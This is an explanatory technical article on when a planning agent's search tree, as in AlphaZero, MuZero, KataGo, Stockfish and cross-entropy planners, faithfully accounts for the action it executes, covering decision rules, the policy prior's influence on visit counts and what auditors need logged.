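# When a planning agent's search tree is a faithful account of its actions

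## How a planning agent builds a search tree, and three questions to ask of it

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by simulating their consequences in a model before it acts. Chess programs are the oldest familiar example. Before moving a piece, a chess program simulates many continuations, scores the position each one reaches and picks a move based on those scores. Go programs, some video-game players and some robot controllers work similarly. For each decision, the program builds a search tree, which records the states it has simulated, the actions that led to them and its estimates of how good they are. The tree's root is the current situation, its branches are actions the agent could take, and the nodes further out are situations the model predicts.

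Many other AI systems are reactive, meaning that a neural network turns an observation into an action with no intermediate steps a person could read. Explanations for reactive agents often highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the action. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, object that this gives little insight into how the agent reached its decision. A search tree at least has steps that a person can inspect one by one, including what the model predicted after an action, how highly the agent rated the result, and which alternatives it tried.

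The tree can still be misleading. The program may have chosen the action by a rule that the display leaves out, or a neural network may have determined the choice before the search began. Branches may be missing, or the simulated futures may be wrong. Each of these faults arises at a particular step in building the tree, so this section first describes how the tree is built.

### The parts of a planning agent

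*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model to select its next action. In background planning, the training procedure uses the model to improve a policy (a mapping from situations to actions), and the agent can later act from that policy without simulation. Only decision-time planning produces a search tree for the decision at hand. Many agents mix the two, and Hamrick and colleagues also tested versions of one agent that search during training and then act from the policy alone. A tree built afterwards for such an agent would have played no part in choosing its actions.

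The standard example of a planning agent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts. The model takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The policy prior gives each move a probability, which a neural network computes from the position before any search. These probabilities guide the search. The value network estimates from the position how the game will end, as a number from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In AlphaZero, one network produces both the prior and the value. Training pushes the prior towards the moves that the search favoured in past games, and the value towards the results of those games. Because the prior summarises what earlier searches found, it can be good enough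 to decide a move by itself.

AlphaZero's developers gave it the exact rules of each game as its model. The program uses them to generate positions, list the legal moves and recognise when a game is over, so every position in its tree could arise in a real game.

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model is a neural network trained to predict what follows an action. MuZero first turns the observation into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. From a hidden state and an action, the network computes the next hidden state and a predicted reward. It also computes a policy prior and a value from each hidden state. The network is trained only to get the rewards, values and priors right, so a hidden state need not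 correspond to a board position or a game screen, and there may be no picture to draw at a node of a MuZero tree. MuZero also filters out illegal moves only at the root, and its simulations can continue past the end of a game, where AlphaZero's stop.

### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero and MuZero both build their trees by Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations. Each simulation is one pass from the root to a new node and back. Both programs run 800 simulations per move when training on board games, and MuZero runs 50 per decision on Atari video games. A simulation has four steps.

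1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks an action by a formula (given below), moves to the node where that action leads, picks again, and continues until it picks an action it has not yet tried from that node.
2. Expansion. The model computes the state that follows the untried action, and the program adds it to the tree as a new node. In MuZero every action leading out of the new node starts with a visit count of zero and a search value of zero.
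3. Evaluation. The network computes a policy prior for the new node and a value v, its estimate of everything still to come. Earlier versions of the method had no such network. As Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, explain, they finished each simulation with a rollout, a run of sampled actions to the end of the game, and used the result.
4. Backup. The program carries the result back along the path and updates each action it passed through.

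The backup is simple arithmetic. Suppose that m steps lead from an action on the path to the new node, with predicted rewards r₁ to r_m along the way. The return for that action is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(m−1)·r_m + γ^m·v

where γ, the discount, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In board games there are no rewards before the end and γ is 1, so G is just v, seen from the side of the player who moved. The program then updates the action's search value Q and its visit count n:

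Q ← (n·Q + G) / (n + 1), and n ← n + 1

Q is thus the average return over every simulation that has passed through the action so far.

That leaves the formula for selection. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, give it in its plainest form. At a node s the program picks

argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c · prior(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)) ]

"Argmax over a" means the action a for which the expression in brackets is largest. Q(s,a) is the action's search value, prior(a) is its probability under the policy prior, and n(a) is its visit count. N is the total number of visits to all the actions at that node. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Instead of a constant, MuZero uses a weight that grows slowly with N, from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

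The second term is an exploration bonus. It is large for an action with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as that action's visits increase. If the search keeps choosing other actions, √N grows while this action's own count stays the same, so its bonus rises until the search tries it or runs out of simulations. MuZero also rescales its search values to between 0 and 1, so that the bonus still has an effect in games with large scores.

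### Four simulations by hand

For example, a delivery robot is at a junction where it can take a corridor to the left or right. Values are estimated chances of arriving on time, from 0 to 1, with no rewards along the way and no discount. The policy prior is 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, and c is 1.25. The new-node values in the table are made up; in a real agent they would come from the value network.

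| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path taken | Value of new node | Left afterwards | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 0.5 | Q = 0.5, n = 1 | Q = 0, n = 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | left | 0.1 | Q = 0.3, n = 2 | Q = 0, n = 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 + 0.354 = 0.654 | 0 + 0.707 = 0.707 | right | 0.8 | Q = 0.3, n = 2 | Q = 0.8, n = 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 + 0.433 = 0.733 | 0.8 + 0.433 = 1.233 | right | 0.6 | Q = 0.3, n = 2 | Q = 0.7, n = 2 |

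Before the first simulation N is zero, so both bonuses are zero and the two corridors tie. The program breaks the tie by choosing the corridor with the higher prior, which is the left one. In the second simulation the left corridor scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √1 / 2, or 0.875. The program goes left again, applies the same formula at the node there, and adds a new node two steps from the root. The new node gets a low value, which lowers the average for left to 0.3.

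In the third simulation, the search chooses the right corridor only because of its bonus, since its search value is still zero. If its prior had been 0.1 instead of 0.4, it would have scored only 0.177. The search would then have gone left a third time, and the tree would still have contained nothing about the right corridor.

After four simulations, the prior is higher for left, the search value is higher for right (0.7 against 0.3), and each action has two visits. The decision rule then selects one action to execute from the finished tree. The robot goes right if the rule selects the action with the highest search value, but there is a tie if the rule selects the most visited action, as AlphaZero's does in competitive play. A fifth simulation would have gone right and broken the tie.

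### Minimax trees, and planning without a tree

Traditional chess engines build a different kind of tree, using depth-limited minimax search. The search expands actions to a fixed number of steps, scores the states at the bottom (the leaves) with an evaluation function, and passes the scores back up. A node takes the highest score among its branches when it is the agent's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will find the strongest reply.

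Suppose the opponent has two replies to action A, worth 0.9 and 0.3 to the agent, and two replies to action B, worth 0.6 and 0.5. Minimax rates A at 0.3 and B at 0.5, and picks B. A plain average would rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.55, and pick A. Monte Carlo tree search also averages, but it runs a growing share of its simulations through the opponent's stronger replies, so with enough simulations its values approach the minimax values.

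The difference matters most to someone checking a tree when an estimate is wrong. Silver and colleagues note that averaging tends to cancel errors in the value network, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root, so a single wrong estimate at a leaf can decide the choice.

The agent that Lam and colleagues studied plays a strategy game called Tug of War, using minimax search with a learned model. The search looks two rounds ahead. It considers 20 of the agent's own actions against 10 of the opponent's in the first round, and 5 against 3 in the second, for up to 3,000 leaves. A learned action ranker decides which actions enter the tree, so it has some of the influence that the policy prior has in AlphaZero.

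Some planners, such as the cross-entropy method (CEM), build no tree. CEM is common in robotics and works on whole sequences of actions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) used it to control a robot arm, with a photograph of the desired result as the goal. The planner draws many random action sequences, using a separate bell-shaped distribution for each time step, and uses a learned model to predict where each sequence would lead. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, moves the distributions towards them and draws again. After several rounds, it returns the average of the final distributions as the plan. The robot executes only the first action, then replans by running the search again.

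In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) used planners that draw 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keep the best 30 each time, so each plan comes from 9,000 candidates. The largest models of this type still plan with CEM, including *RoboJEPA* (2026), whose biggest predictor has 8 billion parameters. CEM leaves an auditor a set of scored sequences, but the plan it returns is an average and will usually match none of them exactly.

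### Three questions

Someone given a search tree as the reason for an action can ask whether the action follows from the tree (decision faithfulness), whether the search made any difference (search contribution), and whether the tree's predictions are accurate (predictive accuracy). An agent can fail on any one of these and pass on the other two, as the example of the delivery robot can illustrate.

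Decision faithfulness means that the executed action follows from the displayed tree by the stated decision rule. Suppose that the robot can also wait at the junction, and that its policy prior favours left. The search gives accurate values of 0.4 for left, 0.8 for right and 0.7 for waiting. According to the display, the robot takes the action with the highest search value. But the robot waits, because its software subtracts 0.2 from the value of any action that uses the motors, to save the battery, and the display omits this subtraction. The predictions were good, and the search affected the outcome, since the prior alone would have sent the robot left. The decision was still unfaithful, because the stated rule selects right from the displayed tree.

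Search contribution is how far the search changed the action from what the policy prior alone would have chosen. Suppose the prior gives left a probability of 0.95. The search rates left at 0.8 and right at 0.5, the robot goes left as the stated rule requires, and it arrives on time about as often as predicted. Every number on the display is correct, but the comparison of 0.8 with 0.5 did not send the robot left, because it would have gone left with the search switched off. The search might still have overruled the prior if a cleaning cart had blocked the corridor, so one such agreement does not prove that the search never changes the action. Finding out requires experiments on the agent.

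Predictive accuracy is how closely the states and values in the tree match what happens when the agent executes the actions. In this example, the prior again favours left, but the search gives going right a value of 0.8 because the model predicts an open door at the far end. The robot follows the stated rule and goes right. The door is locked, as it is every evening, and the real chance of arriving on time that way is nearer 0.1. The tree accurately records why the robot went right, but the prediction behind that choice is wrong. Tian and colleagues show this kind of failure in a real planner. Its model predicted that a navigation plan would reach the goal, but when they executed the plan in the simulator, it ended on the wrong side of a wall.

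The three questions require different evidence. To check decision faithfulness, an auditor can apply the rule to the complete tree and compare the result with a log of what the agent did, without knowing anything about corridors or doors. To check search contribution, the auditor also needs the prior and often has to rerun the agent under changed conditions. To check predictive accuracy, someone has to execute actions in the world or in a trusted simulator and compare the outcomes with the tree's predictions.

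This division is finer than the usual one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. That definition covers decision faithfulness and arguably search contribution, since a tree that only confirmed the action the prior already favored is a poor account of how the agent chose it. They also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because explanation methods will almost always fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Search contribution and predictive accuracy are matters of degree. Decision faithfulness is closer to yes or no for a single action under a fixed rule, and becomes a rate over many actions.

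### Understanding the tree is a separate matter

The three questions do not cover whether a person can follow the tree. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that people find the trees of Monte Carlo tree search hard to read, even though tree-based methods are supposed to be interpretable by nature. The trees are lopsided, an exploration formula shapes them, and their values are averages over many simulations. Users often see only the chosen action or raw statistics such as visit counts, which do not directly explain why the agent rejected the alternatives.

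A tree can pass all three questions even if people can't read it. Nobody can recognize a game position in a MuZero hidden state, but an auditor can still recompute the chosen action from the visit counts at the root. A tree that is easy to read but unfaithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, and that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. A neat tree with a short, sensible-looking line of play deserves the same suspicion.

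Lam and colleagues make the strongest claim for the tree. They call it "a sound certificate of the decision", though they add that a person may find it difficult or impossible to understand fully. The claim is a good one if it is about decision faithfulness, because their agent computes a minimax value for each action at the root and executes the best. Anyone with the whole tree can redo that calculation and must arrive at the same action.

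The certificate checks the calculation but not the predictive accuracy of its inputs, and Lam and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They built their display so that people could look for errors in the learned parts, and those people found predictions that the rules of the game make impossible. The certificate does not cover search contribution either. The action ranker cuts what may be tens of thousands of possible actions down to 20 before the search compares any of them, and the recomputation would give the same result whether the search overturned the ranker's first choice or confirmed it.

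Even checking decision faithfulness requires the whole tree. The display in Lam and colleagues' study opens with the principal variation, the line of play that the search rates best, and users have to expand the rest themselves. They can't confirm from that line alone that the search rated it above the alternatives. With Monte Carlo tree search, the auditor also needs to know the decision rule, because the most visited action may not be the one with the highest search value.

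## Reconstructing the executed action from the recorded search

The first check tests decision faithfulness, which means that the stated decision rule, applied to the logged tree, gives the action the agent executed. A minimax program plays the action with the highest value. Monte Carlo tree search produces a visit count and a search value for each action, and developers have several ways of selecting an action from those numbers.

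### Decision rules in use

In competitive play, AlphaZero chooses the action with the most visits, so it will not choose an action that has one very high estimate but few visits. However, visit counts are biased towards the actions that the policy prior favours.

Other programs sample, which means they pick an action at random with better odds for actions that have more visits. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give MuZero's formula:

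P(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

N(a) is the visit count of action a at the root, and the sum runs over all the actions there. T is the temperature, a positive number that sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, an action's probability is its share of the visits. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the most visited action approaches 1.

A program can also pick the action with the highest search value, regardless of visits. A compromise is to pick the action with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the search value minus a penalty that shrinks as visits increase. In the example below, the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The search ran 100 simulations and ended with three actions at the root.

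| Action | Visits | Search value | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.52 | 60% | 74.2% | 0.52 − 0.129 = 0.391 |
| B | 35 | 0.58 | 35% | 25.3% | 0.58 − 0.169 = 0.411 |
| C | 5 | 0.70 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.70 − 0.447 = 0.253 |

The same tree can justify any of the three actions, depending on the selection rule. The most-visits rule picks A, the highest-value rule picks C, and the lower-bound rule picks B. Sampling can pick any of them, and at a temperature of 1 it picks A only 60% of the time.

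The rules in working programs are more complicated than this. By default, as listed in its example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the open-source Go program KataGo, which is modelled on AlphaZero, uses a lower bound with a margin of five standard deviations, but a move can displace the most visited move only if it has at least 15% as many visits. For the search in the table, that threshold is 9 visits, so B qualifies and C does not. An auditor still could not tell from the table whether B displaces A, because the standard deviations depend on how much the returns varied between simulations, and the table lists only the average returns.

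KataGo also samples its moves, with a default temperature that starts the game at 0.5 and decays to 0.10. With the visit counts above, a temperature of 0.10 would select A 99.5% of the time. The file does not describe how sampling and the lower bound combine, so an auditor would have to find that in the source code. KataGo's search maximises a "utility" that mixes the chance of winning with the expected score, so a display of win rates alone may rank the moves differently from the search.

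Developers have good reasons to use different selection rules in different settings. KataGo's developer, quoted in the forum thread *KataGo Parameters* (2023), found that lower-bound selection added 100 Elo points or more at similar numbers of visits, enough to win about 64% of games against the version without it. But it gave no clear benefit when KataGo was generating training games. An auditor therefore needs to know which rule was active when the program chose the action, as well as which rules it supports.

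Planners that build no tree also have decision rules. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes over from a robot's usual policy when the robot stops making progress. It searches with the cross-entropy method and executes the start of the best sequence it found. V-JEPA 2's planner instead executes the start of an averaged sequence, so the two planners can move an arm differently even when their candidates are identical.

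### How much a match proves

One match between the recomputed action and the executed one is weak evidence. If the same action has the most visits, the highest value and the highest lower bound, the check will pass whichever of those rules the program follows. An auditor learns more from decisions like the one in the table, where the rules select different actions. Suppose the documentation states the most-visits rule, but the program samples at a temperature of 1. It still has a 60% chance of playing A, the most visited action, in a single decision like this. Over ten such decisions, the chance that it plays the most visited action every time is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

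If the stated rule is sampling, almost any single action is consistent with it. The auditor can compare action frequencies over many decisions, but it is better for the program to log each random number it draws. In the example, at a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.60 could select A, a draw from 0.60 to 0.95 B, and anything higher C. If the logged draw is 0.73, the program should have played B, and the auditor can check this as exactly as with any other rule.

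If the reconstructed action doesn't match the executed one, the stated rule may be wrong, the logged tree may be incomplete, or later software may have changed the action. An auditor should find out which before drawing conclusions about the search.

### KataGo against an exact solver

A program can follow its rule for choosing moves perfectly and still play a bad move. Judging the quality of its moves requires positions where the right answer is known. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses Go endgame puzzles for this. In these puzzles the players have already secured most of the board, and the result depends on a few small battles at the edges of their territories. An exact solver can analyse each battle separately, combine the results and list every optimal move, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

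Husna and Müller started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, along with modified versions that separate the battles clearly enough for the solver. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a single mistake can lose the game. They generated 126 more positions by having the solver play out perfect games, and took another 371 from simplified versions of one large problem called C.11.

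They tested a strong and a weak neural network, first without search and then with a search of 100 visits. A move counted as correct if it was on the solver's list. The percentages below are averages over five runs.

| Positions | Number | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
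| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The high scores in the last two rows come partly from easier positions. Many of these have 4 to 10 winning moves, while the original and modified problems usually have one or two. In full games against the solver, the strong network with 500 visits kept its win in 90.8% of games starting from perfect-game positions and in all games starting from the simplified C.11 positions.

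Husna and Müller then doubled the search length ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. An auditor who reruns a decision with a longer search to get a more authoritative tree may get a different and worse move.

Two of the mistakes were examined by tracking each move's visits, win rate, utility and lower bound through searches of more than 200,000 visits. In original problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11, which loses. The win rate and lower bound stayed below 0.4 for every tracked move, including K1. In modified problem C.11, KataGo began to select the winning move P9 after 1,600 visits, but with a longer search it switched to C5, a losing move. The win rates, utilities and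 lower bounds of the losing moves remained high.

None of these measures reliably identified the right move in either problem. The network's estimates were wrong, and a different decision rule would have used the same estimates. But these are only two positions, picked because KataGo got them wrong. Husna and Müller did not compare the rules on all 541 positions, so their results don't show which rule finds the right move most often. The best evidence on that is still the Elo gain from lower bounds, which measures wins against other programs rather than correct moves.

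### Printed lines in chess engines

Chess engines usually show much less than a tree. A typical engine searches one step ahead, then two, and so on until its time runs out, printing its current principal variation and score as it goes. It then announces its move in a separate message. The last printed variation can stop early, and occasionally it starts with a different move from the one announced, though people tend to read it as the reason for that move.

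Lines stop early because of the transposition table, where the engine stores results for positions it has already searched. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so looking up a stored result saves a lot of work. But the table normally stores only a score and perhaps one move, not the full line behind the score. In the forum thread *PV can be shorter than max depth searched*, engine programmers discuss a search to depth 25 that prints only 17 moves. In the extreme case, the engine prints a single move, and everything that supports its score is in the table.

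Programmers know of two remedies for a shortened line. An engine can refuse to use stored scores along the principal variation, which some engines do even though it makes them slightly weaker. It can also rebuild the rest of the line from the table afterwards, but by then newer positions may have overwritten the entries it needs. A shortened line doesn't make the move any worse, so the remedies matter less to a player than to an auditor who wants to recompute the score, which depends on a table that the display omits.

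A different first move is a more serious problem. In *Toubles with pv and reporting best move*, KhepriChess (2023), the programmer of a small engine, gives an example from a log. The last line the engine printed, after a search to depth 7, began with a move from d3 to a6, but the engine played from e2 to h5. Its time had run out during the search to depth 8, after it had found a move it rated higher but before it had printed a new line. When the programmer made the engine play the move from the last completed line instead, it lost more than ten Elo points. Playing the newer move therefore made the engine stronger, but the printed line didn't explain that move.

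Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, has had similar faults for years. The testing site Next Chess Move publishes the notes that Stockfish's programmers write for each change. *Dev Builds » 20161027-0426* (2016) includes a fix for "rare inconsistencies" between the last printed line and the move played. *Dev Builds » 20260228-1055* (2026) includes a fix for another case, in which the engine suppressed its output after someone stopped the search, and the engine then played a move that did not match the last printed line.

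*Dev Builds » 20260409-1956* (Next Chess Move, 2026) describes how the programmer Robert Nurnberg reorganised Stockfish's code in April 2026 so that the engine prints its final line immediately before it extracts the move. Stockfish can run several searches in parallel and take its move from the one it selects as best at the end. Before the change, it could print one line from the main search and another from the selected search. Now it prints only the line from the selected search.

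Even when the first move of the printed line matches the move played, the rest of the display can be inaccurate. Stockfish also outputs a predicted reply from the opponent, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1830* (2026) lists four ways in which this reply could differ from the second move of the printed line. In one, the engine selected the reply and then revised the line using a tablebase, a database of solved endgames. The displayed scores can also be misleading. Engines often establish only that a move's score is at least or at most some value, and they mark such scores as bounds. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026), Stockfish could drop the mark when displaying several moves side by side, so a score from a partial search looked exact.

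These faults are rare, and the programmers fix them when someone reports them, but they are still a good reason to compare the printed line with the executed move automatically on every decision. A person checking a few examples by hand would probably never see one.

### When a network reads the tree

The rules so far are all formulas an auditor can apply to the numbers at the root. Some agents instead build a tree, pass a summary of it to a neural network, and execute the action the network outputs.

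Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, trained agents of this kind. Before each real action, the agent typically takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model. At each step it chooses which action to simulate and whether to return to the root afterwards. The program condenses the resulting tree into a list of numbers, typically fewer than 100, including the average and highest return found for each action and how often the agent tried it. The network receives this list, and can also receive the real state of the environment, before it outputs the real action.

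Training rewards the network only for what happens in the real environment, so the network learns for itself how to search and how to use the results. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agents solved 94.5% of the levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the imaginary steps.

Chung and colleagues list interpretability as an advantage because people can view the agent's plan before it acts. In one of their illustrations, the agent simulates four futures and then follows the third, which they write is "likely due to its high rollout return". "Likely" is appropriate because no rule requires the network to follow the best return. They also note that an agent can learn to ignore the model if planning does not help. Two networks could choose the same action, one because of the returns in the tree and the other because of the real state, without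 using the tree.

Two older designs have the same difficulty. Imagination-augmented agents simulate one future for each available action, and a network then processes the results. MCTSnets replace the fixed formulas of Monte Carlo tree search with learned ones, and they learn by imitating expert actions.

An auditor can still rerun such a network on its logged input, including any memory carried over from earlier steps, and confirm that it outputs the executed action. That shows the log is genuine. But the decision rule is now the whole network, with perhaps millions of parameters, so a successful rerun doesn't show which parts of the tree affected the action. To find out, the auditor has to change parts of the tree and see whether the action changes.

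### Why later steps are not commitments

A displayed plan usually extends well past the agent's next action, but most planning agents search again before they reach the later steps. The new search starts from the situation that has actually arisen and can extend further ahead, so the agent may well choose actions that differ from the displayed plan.

In their main simulated tests, Crosby and colleagues' planner plans ten actions ahead, executes five of them, and returns control to a monitor, which decides whether the robot's usual policy can continue. The planner searches for a position from which that policy can succeed. The last five actions of each plan help the planner score the first five, and the robot may never carry them out. When the planner executed two actions instead of five before it could search again, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 81.0%.

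In two-player games, every second move of the plan belongs to the opponent, who may play a different one. In other settings, chance or an error in the agent's model can also make events differ from the plan. The later moves also have less search behind them. Suppose a search has 500 visits, the limit in KataGo's example configuration, and half the visits at each node go to the best move. The first move of the line has 250 visits, the fifth has about 16 and the eighth has 2. By default, KataGo displays up to 15 moves after the first. KataGo's *Releases* page describes an option that reports the visits behind every move in a line, so that users can judge how reliable the later moves are.

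An auditor can measure how stable the plans are by comparing them with what the agent went on to do. Let a(t, k) be the action that the plan made at time t lists for k steps later, and let e(t + k) be the action the agent executed then. Agreement k steps ahead is

agreement(k) = (number of plans where a(t, k) = e(t + k)) / (number of plans that reach k steps ahead)

At k = 0, the comparison is between the plan's first action and the action executed immediately, so it tests decision faithfulness. From k = 1 onwards, it measures plan stability. Robot actions are continuous and almost never match exactly, so the auditor has to choose a tolerance for counting two actions as a match.

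If the agent follows its plan 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it follows all of the next five steps only 59% of the time, since 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59. Real steps are rarely independent, and the figure can range from 50%, if no plan fails at more than one step, to 90%, if the same 10% of plans fail at every step. An auditor should therefore count the plans that the agent followed in full instead of multiplying the rates for each step.

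In a game, it also helps to separate the agent's changes of plan from the opponent's unexpected replies. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 plans, each with the agent's move, an expected reply and the agent's next move. The opponent makes the expected reply 700 times, and the agent then plays its planned move 630 times. After the other 300 replies, the agent plays its planned move 90 times. Overall agreement is 72%, but it is 90% when the opponent replies as expected. The overall figure is more useful for predicting whether the agent will play the displayed move, while the 90% figure is more informative about the planner.

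Low agreement is not necessarily a fault, because an agent that never revised its plans would be ignoring new information. But it limits what an overseer can approve. An overseer who authorises a robot's next action after looking at a ten-step plan has not authorised the other nine steps, unless the software makes the robot follow them or ask again.

### What the agent has to log

To recompute an action from a saved search tree, an auditor also needs the decision rule with its settings and any random draw. Rebuilding the tree from scratch requires much more, including the original observation, the exact version of the network and every setting that affected the search. KataGo's configuration file gives an idea of how many settings there are. Saving the tree when the agent acts is more dependable than rebuilding it later, but the settings are still worth logging because they let the auditor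 check that the saved tree is genuine.

| What to log | Why it matters | Example from KataGo's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds and draws | They affect both the tree and any sampled action | The program turns the board to a random orientation before the network evaluates it |
| Noise | It sends simulations to actions they would otherwise skip | Analysis mode adds noise at the root |
| Temperature and lower-bound settings | They are part of the decision rule | The temperature changes during the game |
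| Search limits and time cut-offs | They determine when the tree stopped growing | The program searches less when it is winning easily or the opponent passes |
| Number of parallel threads | Threads can finish in a different order each time | The example file uses six |
| Simulations kept from the previous turn | They count towards the visits in the new tree | With a limit of 200 visits and 50 kept, only 150 are new |
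| Filters and overrides after the search | They can change the action without changing the tree | The program can drop moves with too few visits |

Fixed seeds are useful where the software allows them. Crosby and colleagues gave the robot's usual policy the same seed in each pair of simulated trials. The robot moved identically in both trials until the monitor first called the planner, so they could attribute any difference in the outcome to the planner's interventions. A fixed seed may not be enough to reproduce a search that uses several threads, because small timing differences change the order in which simulations update the tree.

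Reopening the position later in an analysis tool is a poor substitute for a log, because the new search tree may look reasonable and still differ from the one that produced the move. KataGo, for example, has different default settings for analysis and play. Apart from the added noise, it tries to limit the influence of earlier moves during analysis but takes them into account during play. In handicap games, it adjusts for the assumed difference in strength between the players only during play.

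Some actions depend on more than one search. By default, KataGo resigns only if its estimate has been below −0.90, on a scale from −1 to 1, for three of its turns in a row, so an auditor with only the last tree could not reproduce a resignation. KataGo also has an optional feature that penalises moves it has played in earlier games. An auditor would need the saved files from those games to reproduce decisions made with this feature.

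When an agent combines a planner with other controllers, the log also has to record which one was controlling the agent. In 16 of Crosby and colleagues' 50 trials on a real robot arm, the monitor never called the planner. All the robot's actions in those trials came from its usual policy, and there was no plan to check them against.

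## How the policy prior can outweigh what the search found

Visit counts are biased towards the actions that the policy prior favours, so an agent that takes the most visited action can pass over one with a higher search value. After a short search, the counts can reflect the prior much more than the search values.

### What the visit counts approximate

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* works out exactly how the prior and the search values combine. The selection formula adds a bonus of c · prior(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)) to each action's search value. Let |A| be the number of actions, and let an action's share of the visits be

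share(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

The formula counts one extra visit for every action, to avoid dividing by zero. The score that the search uses to select an action is then

score(a) = Q(a) + λ · prior(a) / share(a), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

Each visit increases an action's share and lowers its score, so over many simulations the scores approach a common level, α. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, explain the result in this way. If every score equals α, then

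share(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the one number above all the search values that makes the shares add up to 1.

Grill and colleagues proved that these shares also solve an optimisation problem. Of all the ways y to divide probability among the actions, they give the largest value of

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(prior, y), with KL(prior, y) = Σ prior(a) · log(prior(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the average search value of an action sampled from y. The second term is a penalty for leaving the prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. If the prior gives an action any probability, the penalty grows without limit as y's probability for that action approaches zero, so the solution never rules the action out. Researchers call this kind of problem regularised policy optimisation. AlphaZero's developers designed their formula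 by hand, independently of this theory, but its visit counts track the solution.

λ sets the size of the penalty. Its numerator grows with √N and its denominator with N, so once there are many more simulations than actions, four times as many simulations roughly halve λ. This makes sense because a search value that averages more returns is usually more reliable, so the agent has less need of the prior.

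The visit counts follow the solution closely only if the search is long relative to the number of actions. Grill and colleagues showed that, if the solution stays constant, no action's share of the visits differs from its share in the solution by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With 50 simulations, this limit is about 2 percentage points for 2 actions. For the 362 possible actions on a full-size Go board, it is 88 points, so the visit counts could still be far from the solution.

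### Two actions and a strong prior

Suppose the first action has a prior of 0.95 and a search value of 0.50, and the second has a prior of 0.05 and a search value of 0.60. As before, c is 1.25. At 50 simulations, λ is 1.25 × 7.07 / 52, or 0.170, and α is 0.6805. The first action's share is 0.170 × 0.95 / 0.1805, or about 89%, and the second's is 0.170 × 0.05 / 0.0805, or about 11%.

| Simulations | λ | Share of first action (value 0.50) | Share of second action (value 0.60) |
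|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.170 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| 200 | 0.088 | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| 500 | 0.056 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The shares are equal when λ is 1/18, at about 502 simulations. In a shorter search, an agent that takes the most visited action executes the first action, even though the search rates the second higher at every budget in the table. MuZero usually runs 50 simulations on Atari, which is below that threshold, and 800 on board games, which is above it.

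At 50 simulations, the search tree is a faithful account of the decision if the stated rule is to take the most visited action, but not if the stated rule is to take the action with the highest value. Either way, the search did not change the choice, since the prior alone would also have picked the first action.

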